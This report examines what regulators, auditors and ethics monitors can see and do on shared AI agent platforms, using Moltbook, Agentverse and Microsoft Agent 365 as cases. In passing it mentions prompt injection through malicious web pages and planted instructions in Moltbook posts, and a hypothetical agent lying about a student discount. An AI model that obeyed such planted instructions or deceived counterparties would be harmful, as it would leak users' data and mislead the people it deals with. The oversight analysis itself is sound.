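# Access for Regulators, Auditors and Ethics Monitors on Shared Platforms of AI Agents

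## What there is to observe on a shared agent platform, and who asks to see it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, with little supervision of each step. A shared agent platform is a system on which many agents run or meet. The agents may all belong to one company or act for many owners who have never dealt with one another. The platform operator is the organisation that runs the platform and holds its records. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation it acts for. Regulators, auditors and others who must judge the agents from outside are usually neither operators nor deployers, so what they can find out depends on which records exist, who holds them, and how much the holder is required or willing to show.

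### One task and the records it leaves

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) of four UK regulators, describes a travel system in which a supervisor agent waits for an accommodation agent to finish before handing work to a flight agent. A small firm might use such a system to send an employee to a conference in Lisbon.

| Step | What happens | Record that can exist | Who can hold it |
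|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The firm asks for a trip under £900 | The prompt, the time, the account that sent it | The firm; the company running the agent |
| Permission | The firm lets the agent read a calendar and charge one card | The scope, the limit, the expiry date, the person who approved it | The platform operator; the card issuer, for the card |
| Messages | The supervisor agent asks the hotel and flight agents for offers | Each message, with identifiers for sender and recipient | The platform operator, if messages pass through its system; otherwise the companies running the agents |
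| Tool calls | The flight agent searches an airline's booking interface and pays | The request and the reply | The company running the flight agent; the airline |
| Result | The supervisor agent reports a booking | The report, the ticket, the price | The firm; the platform operator; the airline, for the ticket |

Linked together, these records form a trace of one agent's messages, tool calls, permissions and results. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a log may also contain error codes, pass or fail scores if the agent was being tested, and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a separate log for each component of an agent, because a faulty filter can contribute to an incident just as the model can.

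Nobody in the example automatically holds the whole trace. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that the company running an agent (the "deployer") can see everything that goes in and comes out, while a tool provider such as the airline sees only the requests to its own service. Even the deployer may decide not to store inputs, to protect the privacy of the customers who instruct the agent (the "users").

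What can be observed also depends on the recording method. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes instrumentation built into the software that runs an agent from interception of the agent's requests as they leave that software. Instrumentation can capture intermediate steps, but someone who controls the software has to install it. A platform operator can intercept requests from agents it does not run, but this misses anything an agent does not send.

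Ordinary computer security has the same problem. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of security controls that when a request crosses from one organisation to another, often only the first system records who made it, while later systems record that the person was authorised. The airline's log might therefore show a valid request from a booking agent but not the firm the agent was buying for. NIST's solution is for the organisations to agree to share audit records, and they have to negotiate this before anything goes wrong.

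### Performance, safety and conduct

An observer may want to know whether the agent does its task. The useful records for judging this kind of performance are task descriptions, outcomes, costs and times over many runs, and summary statistics are often enough. An auditor who wants to know how often the travel agent stays within budget needs to read only a sample of its messages, to check that the trips counted as successes really were.

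Safety concerns whether the agent could cause serious harm, including harm it has not yet caused. Logs of routine work are weak evidence of this, because ten thousand uneventful bookings show little about what the agent would do if a malicious web page contained instructions to send out card numbers. The observer has to create that situation in a test environment, and may also want to see records of past incidents and examine the model's internals.

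Conduct is how the agent treated rules and people. An agent that finds the cheapest fare by claiming a student discount for passengers who are not students would score well on performance, and only the text of its requests would show the lie. To judge conduct, an observer needs detailed traces, including a record of the permission in force at the time, to tell a breach from an authorised act. These traces are also the records most likely to contain personal information about people who never agreed to deal with an agent.

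Some misconduct is visible only across many cases. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates over a long period, whose bias may become clear only when someone compares the use of such agents across many companies. DRCF also warns that harm can arise across a network of agents that each look harmless. An observer of conduct may therefore need both full individual traces and statistics for the whole platform.

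### Regulators, auditors and ethics monitors

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand information or impose measures within its remit. DRCF's members are the UK authorities for competition, financial conduct, information rights and communications. A single retail assistant could raise issues for all of them. They agree that existing law covers agents. The Information Commissioner's Office's rules, for instance, require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement, and the Competition and Markets Authority can impose remedies on large technology firms it has designated under the digital markets regime.

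An auditor is an independent body that checks an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Its access normally comes from a contract with that organisation or from a law that requires the audit. Under a contract, the organisation helps decide what the auditor sees.

Ethics monitors watch for harm to people's rights or interests. They include equality bodies, ethics boards and independent researchers. An equality body may have statutory powers, a company's ethics board has whatever powers the company gives it, and a researcher without a legal right of access has to ask for permission.

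### Roles and the five permissions

Platforms commonly use role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role and then assigns people to it, instead of setting each person's permissions separately. NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* credits David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn with formalising the model in 1992. An observer role is one for someone who does not run agents on the platform.

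Suppose the travel platform admits an auditor to check whether agents kept to their spending limits in March. The operator creates a role that can read March's spending permissions and payment records, and assigns her to it. If a colleague takes over, he gets the same role. The role does not give access to passport numbers or hotel messages, because the check does not require them. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines this principle as restricting access to the minimum necessary for the assigned tasks.

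Separation of duties also means that no one role can both perform an action and alter the evidence of it. NIST's *SoD* entry gives the example of payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. On the travel platform, the engineer who sets the agents' spending limits must not be able to edit the payment log, and neither must the auditor. The rule restricts the operator's own administrators most. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, which reproduces a NIST control, explains that privileged users who are subject to audit may block the logging or change the records. NIST's catalogue also provides for logging searches of personal data, so that the auditor's own searches are recorded.

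A role can combine five permissions:

- To read is to open records as they stand, such as a trace or a written policy.
- To query is to put a question to the records and receive an answer, such as the number of payments above £900, perhaps without seeing a single payment.
- To test is to give the agent, or a copy of it, inputs of the observer's own choosing and watch the response.
- To interview is to question the people who build, run or use the agent.
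- To intervene is to pause, restrict or stop an agent, or to order someone else to do so.

Assessors obtain evidence by examining, interviewing and testing, according to NIST's *assessment method* entry. On a platform with millions of records, examining can mean reading records or querying them, and the two expose very different amounts of personal information. Intervention, such as pausing an agent, gathers no evidence and belongs with a different kind of authority. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), a design for company agents, makes the same distinction in administrators' rights. It lists access to identity records and task histories separately from the power to activate, pause or terminate an agent. Testing can become intervention by accident, since a test booking on the live platform may take a real seat.

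### Black-box and white-box access

Observers who have permission to test a model may have different levels of access to it. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the whole system, including the weights (the numbers set during training) and the internal activity as the model works, and can train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) places grey-box access, a partial view of the internals, between the two. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to information around the system: source code, training data, internal test results and details of deployment.

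Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access, first because there are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also cannot examine the parts of the system separately. If the travel agent refuses to leak a card number, the refusal may come from a filter on the output, and the underlying model might comply without it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the flaw. With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internals to search for failures efficiently, and can train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. Handing over the weights creates a risk of theft, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any procedure they like on the model without being able to copy it.

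*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access yields concrete evidence about the actual system, is easy for auditors to repeat, and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest, since both works accept that some audits need more access, though which audits need it remains open.

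Both works deal mainly with auditing an AI system, but on a platform there are also interactions between agents to observe. An auditor who had the travel agent's weights still wouldn't know what it told the hotel agent in March. Traces of these interactions probably matter more than the weights for questions of conduct, though the weights may well matter more for questions of safety.

### Visibility into AI agents

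Chan and colleagues' paper seems to be the first systematic account of what outsiders need to see of agents in use. They focus on deployment because tests before release don't cover what happens when customers connect an agent to new tools or give it different instructions. They define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" certain agents are used, and they assess three kinds of measure that could provide it.

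An agent identifier shows that an agent took part in an interaction, and may also show which one. It might be a watermark in an image or a header on a request to an airline. Its designers must choose which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies one particular agent. An attached "agent card" can describe the underlying system and its test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator who receives complaints about a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. For this kind of accountability, the platform must also separately link the identifier to a legal person.

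Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and flags or blocks what looks wrong. It doesn't require a log, so it suits businesses with confidential data. However, it catches only what can be recognised immediately, such as a payment over the limit or a leak of sensitive information. A monitor that covers many agents could also flag patterns among them, such as prices that move together in a way that suggests collusion.

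Activity logs are used for slower inquiries, such as tracing an incident to its cause or finding a kind of harm that no one had thought to look for. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to be kept after the agents they describe are gone, because some harms take years to appear. Fuller logs are more useful to investigators, but they cost more to keep and analyse, and they expose more about the people involved.

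Chan and colleagues' first of two warnings is that if agents take over much of what people do, information about agents becomes information about their users, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. They would limit how detailed the information is, so that an observer may see aggregated statistics, records without names, or records that identify people. They would also limit how much of it an observer can see, from all records, to the results of approved searches, to particular records for which the observer must give a compelling reason. Each observer should get the minimum that a legitimate purpose requires, and an independent adjudicator could rule on requests for identities. Some supervision does need names. The US futures regulator, for example, collects the names of traders above a set size so that it can add up one trader's positions across several brokers.

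The second warning is about concentrated power. People can run agents on their own or rented machines, where the companies that normally host agents cannot oversee them. Cloud providers could watch for large deployments, and tool providers could refuse agents without identifiers. But a few cloud companies dominate the market, and monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If banks and airlines accepted only agents from certified companies, users would be under strong pressure to choose those companies, however intrusive their logging. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and free, open-source identifiers, or requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools. They do not call for any of the measures to be adopted immediately, and they concede that people who can see a harm may still lack the power to stop it.

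Later work has picked up all three. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, observes that developers can design agents to record themselves in more detail than human agents ever do, but that visibility remains limited. *AudAgent* (2025) presents a tool that shows users in real time what their agents are doing with personal data, arguing that a log read afterwards comes too late for them to step in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts logs of the full chain of execution among the foundational controls for agents that work across organisations, along with identifiers that can tell apart two copies of one agent. It also reports that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires such logging.

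In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.9% of software practitioners wanted persistent information or audit logs from agents. They wanted these for their own review, which doesn't mean they would agree to show them to an auditor. Not all platforms provide such records. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, offered only a rolling window of log lines, with no traces or searchable history.

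## Platforms where agents of many owners meet: Moltbook and Agentverse

Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr launched in January 2026, is a discussion site for AI agents, laid out like Reddit. Agentverse, developed by Fetch.ai, hosts agents and provides a public directory and payments. On both platforms the agents belong to many owners, most of whom have no dealings with one another. Moltbook publishes most of what its agents write to one another, while Agentverse keeps its agents' messages private.

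### What visitors and the operator could see on Moltbook

Agents use Moltbook through an API, an interface built for programs. According to a copy of Moltbook's joining instructions on LM Studio, the agent registers a name and a description. Moltbook sends back a secret key, which the agent needs for every later request, and a claim link for its owner. To activate the account, the owner verifies an email address and then posts a verification message on X.

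After that, as the programmer Simon Willison explains, the agent fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook's website at intervals of four hours or more and follows them. The operator can therefore do more than observe the agents, because whoever controls the file can direct every agent that follows it.

The table combines what the security company Wiz found in Moltbook's database with what Moltbook's January 2026 privacy policy lists.

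| Record | Any visitor | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, comments and karma (reputation) scores | Yes | Yes |
| The owner's X handle | Yes, on the agent's profile | Yes |
| The owner's email address | No | Yes |
| Private messages between agents | No | Yes |
| Keys that let a program act as an agent | No | Yes |
| IP addresses and browser types | No | Yes |
| The owner's instructions to the agent | No | No, unless the owner shares them |

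### The exposed database

For a few hours, outsiders could also see data normally visible only to the operator. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that its researchers were browsing the site on 31 January 2026 when they found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts which rows each person may read. Moltbook's database had no such restrictions, so anyone with the key could read and edit all of it. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the platform's code.

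Moltbook's database held 1.5 million agents' keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of the conversations, agents had given each other working passwords for other services, including OpenAI's. Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours later. Wiz says it has deleted the data, but does not say how long the database had been open before the report.

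The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. An outsider would have had to go through the profiles one by one to estimate this, but the operator could have found it with a single query. To check a platform's claims about its size, a regulator therefore needs permission to query the records, but not to see anyone's email address.

The ratio shows that the headline figure of 1.5 million agents was inflated, which was easy to do because anyone could register agents in a loop without limit. It doesn't show who wrote the posts, so it doesn't quite establish Wiz's conclusion that Moltbook was largely people running fleets of bots. In January, Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) allowed each X account to claim only one agent, so either the operator did not enforce the limit or nobody had claimed most of the 1.5 million. The Decoder reports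 that later research also put the real number of agents far below the headline figure.

The ability to edit posts is a worse problem than the leak for anyone who wants to use the posts as evidence. Wiz changed the title of a live post to prove that it could, and then could not change it back because the repair had locked it out. Before the repair, anyone else could have rewritten any post in the same way. Wiz says this casts doubt on all posts, votes and karma scores from that period. A researcher who downloaded the posts afterwards would need an older copy to detect a change.

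### What researchers learned from public posts

By the end of February 2026, several research groups had published analyses of Moltbook's public content, with different assumptions about who was writing it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an agent driven by a language model. It counts over two million registered agents and calls Moltbook the largest public society of its kind. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) more carefully describes posting and voting as intended for agents, and warns that the platform's novelty and speed raise doubts about validity. The caution was justified, since Wiz had found that a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request and that Moltbook had no way to check whether a poster was an agent.

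Some findings hold no matter who wrote the posts, so a regulator worried about manipulation could use them without knowing who was behind each account. For example, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites one study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, and another in which 18.4% of posts contained language urging the reader to act.

Other findings depend on whether AI agents run the accounts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of which accounts make claims about identity, covers 15 days of posts. In that time, 13.1% of authors posted every day, and the busiest account made 6,384 posts, or about one every three and a half minutes, day and night. No person types at that rate for two weeks, but a simple script could do it without a language model. The study did not check that the accounts were non-human. It also had no comparable human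 posts, for example from Reddit's machine-learning forum, so it could not show whether the patterns were peculiar to agents.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to separate people from agents by timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, and a person who steps in disturbs the rhythm. The paper measured how much the gaps between an account's posts varied and combined this with other signals. It traced the posts about AI consciousness, which outsiders had taken as a sign of machines awakening, to agents with clear signs of human involvement. The agents it classed as autonomous behaved less like a society:

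- 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post, with no longer conversation.
- Agents returned each other's comments 23 times less often than people do on human social networks.
- 85.9% of first contacts between two agents came from one of them finding a new post in its feed.

The timing of posts helps show whether a person or an agent is behind them, but it can mislead in both directions. A person can put a script on a timer, and an agent that also answers its owner's messages may post irregularly. Sometimes other evidence reveals human involvement. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*, people exploiting the platform's security holes staged one of its most viral posts, in which an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language.

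Proving that a model wrote a post would not show how much of it a person had dictated. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners probably prescribe almost everything, while others leave the agent a lot of freedom. The paper also reports that people got around agent verification to run spam campaigns and to plant instructions in posts for other agents to obey. A reader can see that such a post is harmful but cannot tell whether the owner asked for it.

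Access to everything the operator holds would not settle this either. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a program that owners install on their own devices, so the instructions stay on those devices. An investigator would need the owner's files, or perhaps the records of the company that supplies the model. The investigator would also need a definition to apply, but Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, said in remarks reported by Fortune (2026) that there was "no definition for an authentic AI".

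### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price and hired both founders (Fortune, 2026). Existing users could stay for the time being. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah praising the team for creating a registry in which "agents are verified and tethered to human owners". At the time of the exposure, the link to an owner consisted of an email address and an X account, and verification did not establish that a Moltbook account belonged to an AI.

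The January terms made agents responsible for what they posted and owners responsible for monitoring them. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reports that within days of the purchase, new terms made users fully responsible for their agents' actions and set a minimum age of 13. The new terms are clearer about who is to blame, since an agent can't pay a fine or answer a letter, but a regulator can't identify the user from them.

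### What Agentverse lacks

Agentverse's directory, the Almanac, listed more than 36,000 agents in early 2026. Anyone can look up an agent's address, where to send it messages and which protocols it supports. Surveying all the agents is harder because, as *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* found, the search function stops at 10,000 results. A search for "finance" returned all 1,135 matches, but a search for "assistant" hit the limit, so an auditor could not use that search to draw a random sample of assistants. Visitors can't read agents' messages, because an agent's mailbox opens only to a program that proves it is that agent.

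The paper examined 204 documented functions of the platform's interface and identified 62 missing capabilities. It also set out seven layers that a complete platform should have by 2030. Agentverse has at least the beginnings of most of these layers.

| Layer | What Agentverse has | What the paper would add |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | An address derived from each agent's cryptographic key | Identities that other platforms can check; records of each run on a blockchain |
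| Runtime | One running copy of each agent | Isolation between agents; separate permissions for each |
| Memory | A simple store of named values | Searchable histories; memory that agents can share |
| Communication | Its own chat protocol and mailboxes | Direct support for other protocols; a way to ask a human |
| Services | Almost no managed data services | Databases, file storage, task queues |
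| Observability | Recent log lines | Full traces, cost records, analysis of behaviour |
| Economy | Payments and star ratings | Fuller reputation scores; a registry of who operates each agent |

Of the paper's proposals, the action log, the escalation path and the registry matter most to outside observers, but the paper gives only a few lines to each.

Every hosted agent would have a log of its actions that nobody could alter. The platform would also keep full traces, including each use an agent makes of its memory. Start and stop times, resource use and a hash of each output would go on a blockchain. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. If an owner gave an auditor a doctored output, she could detect the change because its hash would not match the one on the blockchain. But she could not recover the original output from the hash,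 so she would still need the owner or the operator to provide it.

The escalation path would be a standard way for an agent to ask for human oversight, with a record that others could check later. A purchasing agent might use it when a supplier suddenly asks for payment to a new account. The paper doesn't say who must answer, how quickly, or whether the agent has to wait. Since the agent makes the request, the path doesn't help when the agent doesn't notice a problem. It also gives a regulator no way to stop the agent.

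The registry would adapt banks' "know your customer" checks to agents. An entry would hold verifiable statements of who operates the agent, what it is for, which safety certificates it has and whether it complies with the rules. The paper does not specify who would check these statements or who could read them.

It rates the absence of all three as a medium problem, less serious than the lack of databases or file storage. The ratings reflect how much each gap hurts people who run agents in production. An auditor would probably rank the missing log first.

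The platform's design may also make enforcement harder. According to the paper, no single company owns the Almanac or the agents' identities, and nobody can revoke them unilaterally. A regulator could perhaps order Fetch.ai to stop hosting an agent, but that might not remove the agent's identity or prevent its owner from running it elsewhere.

### Tying an agent to a legal person

A registry is useful for accountability only if its entries lead to someone who can answer for the agent. A complete link takes several steps:

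1. The platform gives the agent an identifier and a secret key. On Agentverse, the identifier is an address derived from the key.
2. A person proves that they control the agent. On Moltbook, the owner does this with the claim link and the message on X.
3. A registrar checks who that person is, using a passport or, for a company, an official register.
4. The person accepts responsibility for the agent. The registry records what they have authorised it to do and from what date, and updates the entry if the agent changes hands.
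5. The agent signs each request with its key, so that the recipient can verify the signature and find the registry entry.

According to its joining instructions, Moltbook's registration process ended with proof of control over an X account. Agentverse gives agents cryptographic identities, but *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* found no cryptographic proof linking a particular action to the agent that took it.

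*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. The paper proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to one or more identified legal persons, with machine-readable legal terms that a system checks whenever the agent acts. The registry is still a design, and the paper lists practical testing among the open questions.

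If 500 accounts on a platform promote the same fraudulent investment, a registry linking accounts to their owners might show that three people own them all. An investigator could then ask those three for their agents' instructions and logs. Maartje Nugteren argues in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* for verifiable identifiers so that investigators can establish which agents took part in an interaction.

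Knowing who took part doesn't show who caused the harm. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of the cases.

An identifier can also lead to the wrong person. While Moltbook's keys were exposed, anyone could have posted as any agent, and an investigator who looked up that agent in a registry would have found its innocent owner. Investigators therefore need to know both who owned the key and whether it was secure at the time of the post.

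### Protecting lawful users

The main objection to these registries is that most of the people in them will have done nothing wrong. OX Security points out that Moltbook's records could connect an agent to its owner's IP address and X account, which may lead to a phone number and a location. People also give their agents access to private accounts such as Google and WhatsApp. If an agent asks other agents about debt or illness, strangers could trace the question back to its owner. The risk is real, since 35,000 email addresses were exposed in the platform's first days.

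One reply is to reveal an owner's identity only on a justified request. The public would see the agent's identifier and perhaps a statement that a registrar had checked its owner, but not the owner's name. A regulator would have to say which agent it was investigating, what the agent had done and why the name was necessary. An independent adjudicator, of the kind Chan and colleagues suggest, would decide. If the request succeeded, the registrar would release that one name and record the disclosure.

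Many inquiries would not require the owners' names. The registrar could confirm that the 500 accounts promoting the investment had three owners without naming them. The operator could also suspend the accounts by their identifiers while the adjudicator considered the request, so the names could stay private without allowing the fraud to continue.

This reply deals with misuse by observers, and only if the adjudicator is willing to refuse weak requests. The names could still be stolen, because they have to be stored somewhere. Keeping them with an organisation separate from the platform would help, since someone who copied the platform's database would get the posts and identifiers but no list of names. Moltbook instead showed X handles on public profiles and kept email addresses in the same database as private messages. Even with separate storage, an agent's posts might contain enough personal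 detail to identify its owner.

### No standing role for outside observers

Neither platform appears to offer regulators or auditors a standing role. Moltbook's January terms cover agents and the human users who observe and manage them, but give no special access to anyone else. The analysis of Agentverse describes no role for an outside observer and does not list this absence among the 62 gaps it identifies. A regulator that wanted to read private messages on either platform would have to rely on its own legal powers, and an auditor would need the operator's agreement.

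## An enterprise platform: the roles Microsoft offers for watching agents

Microsoft sells Agent 365 to organisations that want to keep track of the AI agents their staff build, buy and use. Unlike Moltbook and Agentverse, it puts an organisation's agents under one administration, and it has roles for people who watch agents without running them. Microsoft announced at its Ignite conference in November 2026 that Agent 365 held more than 50 million agents, as Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports. The figure is Microsoft's own and doesn't show how many of those agents do regular work.

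Agent 365 holds the register of agents, along with data on their activity. Two older products hold other records. Entra, Microsoft's system for accounts and permissions, gives agents identities through Entra Agent ID and logs their sign-ins. Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, holds audit logs and lets authorised staff search conversations. Each customer has its own tenant, a separate instance of Entra with its own accounts and data.

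### What a firm can see of its own agents

*What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) is Microsoft's account of the product at its general release on 1 May. The register lists each agent's publisher, owner and permissions, and the data and tools it can reach. A map shows which agents connect to which. Features still in preview at that date import agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds and detect OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents, on company Windows computers. An employer could therefore learn that an employee runs an OpenClaw agent on a work computer, though not necessarily what the employee has told it to do.

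The register has gaps. The details it gives about an agent depend on the software used to build it, and it shows unfinished agents only if they come from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, according to Microsoft's guide to agent management. Entra's administration site shows only agents with an Entra identity, while Agent 365 also lists agents without one, according to Microsoft's notes on the register. An auditor who counted agents in Entra would probably miss some.

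Agent 365 also records each run of an agent, its tool use, its calls to a model, timings and errors, and sometimes the inputs and outputs. Microsoft's own building tools send this data automatically once the customer has a licence. Developers who build agents with other software have to connect them and choose what to send. *Control 3.14*, part of a governance guide for financial firms, warns that a custom agent without this connection doesn't appear in the dashboard's figures, and that connecting it later won't recover its earlier activity. The dashboard may therefore miss agents that developers built with little supervision, which an auditor would particularly want to see.

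Microsoft also links agents to people inside the firm. Microsoft's documentation describes three relationships:

- An owner handles the technical side, such as setup and credentials.
- A sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it, without having technical control.
- A manager is responsible for the agent within the company hierarchy and can request access on its behalf.

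Every Entra agent identity needs at least one sponsor, which links the agent to a responsible person. Moltbook's registration did not reliably provide this link. A firm can make it more easily because it already knows who its employees are. The sponsor is the obvious person for an outside auditor to interview.

The requirement doesn't cover agents without an Entra identity, and a sponsor is not the same as an owner. The Agent 365 dashboard counts agents that have no owner and prompts administrators to assign one. Pozin and Baroudi also describe a rule that automatically reassigns some ownerless agents. An owner assigned this way may know nothing about the agent.

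### Who can view agents and who can change them

In February 2026, *Administrator Role Catalog*, from the same guide for financial firms, reported that only the Global Administrator and AI Administrator roles could administer Agent 365, and that Microsoft planned no read-only role for the general release. If so, an internal auditor would have needed a role that could also delete the agents being audited.

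That is no longer the case. On 30 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that AI Reader, a role for viewing agents' usage, health and configuration, would be released in early May. Some actions, including approving agents and assigning owners, still require one of the two administrator roles. In *AI agent ownership change*, an August post on Microsoft's user forum, Feldborg (2026) asked about transferring a colleague's agent, and another member replied that this now required one of those two roles.

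The table shows the roles most relevant to observers, with administrator roles for comparison. It draws on Microsoft's list of Entra roles and, for Copilot Studio, on Help Net Security's *Microsoft turns Copilot Studio into an AI agent control center* (2026). The Purview role names come from *Administrator Role Catalog*.

| Role | What it can view | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Global Administrator | Almost everything in the tenant | Almost everything |
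| AI Administrator | All agents, their usage and health | Approves, blocks and deletes agents; assigns owners; manages agents' credentials |
| Agent ID Administrator | Agent identities | Creates, disables and deletes identities; changes their owners |
| AI Reader | All agents, their usage, health and settings; users, groups and applications | Service health dashboards |
| Global Reader | Everything a Global Administrator can view | Nothing |
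| Reports Reader | Usage reports and sign-in logs | Nothing |
| Usage Summary Reports Reader | Usage reports without details of users | Nothing |
| Analytics Viewer (Copilot Studio) | One agent's metrics | Nothing |
| Audit Reader (Purview) | Audit logs | Nothing |
| Data Security AI Content Viewer (Purview) | Sensitive content that Purview's policies have flagged | Nothing |

AI Reader gives wider access than its name suggests. *What's new in Microsoft Entra RBAC documentation* (2026) dates the role's addition to April and a revision to June. *Ai Reader* (2026), a comparison of successive versions of Microsoft's documentation, shows that the June revision labelled the role "privileged", a label Microsoft also gives Global Reader and Global Administrator. The comparison also records a further revision, according to which the role can read information about users, groups and applications as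 well as agents. The "privileged" label makes sense because someone who stole an AI Reader's password couldn't alter an agent but could find out which agents have the most access and who looks after them.

The announcement said that AI Readers cannot make changes, but the documentation shows that they can configure dashboards that report whether Microsoft's services are working. This exception hardly matters for an audit, but the difference between AI Reader and AI Administrator does. According to Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, AI Administrators can manage agents' credentials and grant an agent permissions across the whole tenant. An auditor with this role may be able to use an agent's credentials to act as that agent, which could contaminate her own evidence.

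The sign-in log records when an agent gained access to a service and has a filter that separates agents from human users. Microsoft lists Reports Reader as the minimum role for reading this log. Entra's audit log records who created, changed or deleted an agent's identity, and which template the agent came from. It also records operations that an agent started or performed in the tenant. Microsoft's description of the two logs doesn't mention agents' tool calls or the content of their messages.

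For those, an observer needs the activity data or Purview. Microsoft makes a similar division within the firm. IT administrators see an agent's aggregated activity, while data security administrators can view all of it in Purview's audit logs. Security staff can also query the data, and one of Pozin and Baroudi's example queries lists the agents whose tools run with their creator's credentials, which could give an agent more access than it should have.

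Separate tools cover the content of messages. Purview's eDiscovery, which lawyers use to preserve and search evidence, can find conversations between people and agents, along with the documents an agent opened. Communication Compliance checks such conversations for unethical or inappropriate behaviour. Pozin and Baroudi describe both tools as covering messages between people and agents, but they don't mention messages between two agents. The activity data may show that one agent called another, but if a purchasing agent misled a supplier's agent during the call, an investigator might not find the misleading message.

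The reading roles let an observer read or query records, but none is designed for testing an agent, and Analytics Viewer explicitly excludes the testing tools. An auditor who wanted to see how an agent reacts to a fraudulent invoice would have to ask the firm to set up a test, preferably on a copy that can't make real payments.

Microsoft announced that Purview also logs by default when administrators publish, deploy, update or remove agents, and records which administrator did so. An auditor can use this log to see whether someone changed an agent just before the audit. The log is weaker evidence against Global Administrators, who Microsoft warns have almost unlimited access to the organisation's settings and most of its data. Microsoft recommends having as few people in this role as possible.

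### An auditor who needs three months of tool calls

Suppose an external auditor wants to know whether a firm's invoice agent paid any invoice from July to September 2026 without first looking up the purchase order. She needs all the agent's tool calls from those months. According to *Control 3.14*, the record of a tool call includes the tool's name, the time it took, the result and, where the firm's data policy permits, the inputs. Without the inputs, she could see that the agent looked up a purchase order before paying, but not whether it was the right one.

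Microsoft recommends AI Reader as the least-privilege role for viewing all agents, and *Control 3.14* recommends it for internal auditors. Agent 365 deletes activity data after 30 days, so if the auditor started work on 1 October, she would find September's data but nothing from July or August. She might also see only totals, since Microsoft describes the administrators' view of activity as aggregated.

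Purview is more promising. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the activity data, including tool calls, feeds into Purview. *Control 3.14* adds that staff can search the audit log for tool calls as a record type, and that Purview keeps the log for a year under Microsoft's E3 licence and longer under E5. A year would cover the audit comfortably, but the firm should confirm these periods for its own licence and settings before relying on them.

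| Role | The invoice agent's tool calls | Access she doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics Viewer | None, only metrics | Very little |
| AI Reader | At most the last 30 days, perhaps only as totals | Every other agent; users, groups and applications |
| Audit Reader | Probably all three months | Records of other agents and of employees |
| Global Reader | At least what AI Reader shows | Everything else that a Global Administrator can view |

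Audit Reader therefore fits best, though still poorly. *Administrator Role Catalog* describes it as read-only search of the audit log, with no limit to a particular agent. The log also covers what employees do in Microsoft's office software, so an auditor checking invoices could look up which files a manager had opened.

Time-limited access would reduce the risk. With Entra's Privileged Identity Management, a firm can make an auditor eligible for a role, which she activates for a limited time only when she needs it. In a three-week audit, three two-hour sessions would leave her access open for six hours, compared with 504 hours under a permanent assignment. Someone who stole her password would therefore usually be unable to use that access. But the time limit doesn't narrow what she can search during those six hours.

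Logging her searches would let the firm check afterwards whether she had looked at anything except the invoice agent. But her searches may not be logged automatically. Microsoft's announcement about logging administrators' actions lists changes to agents and their settings, not searches by people with reading roles. Before giving her access, the firm should run a trial search and check that it leaves a record.

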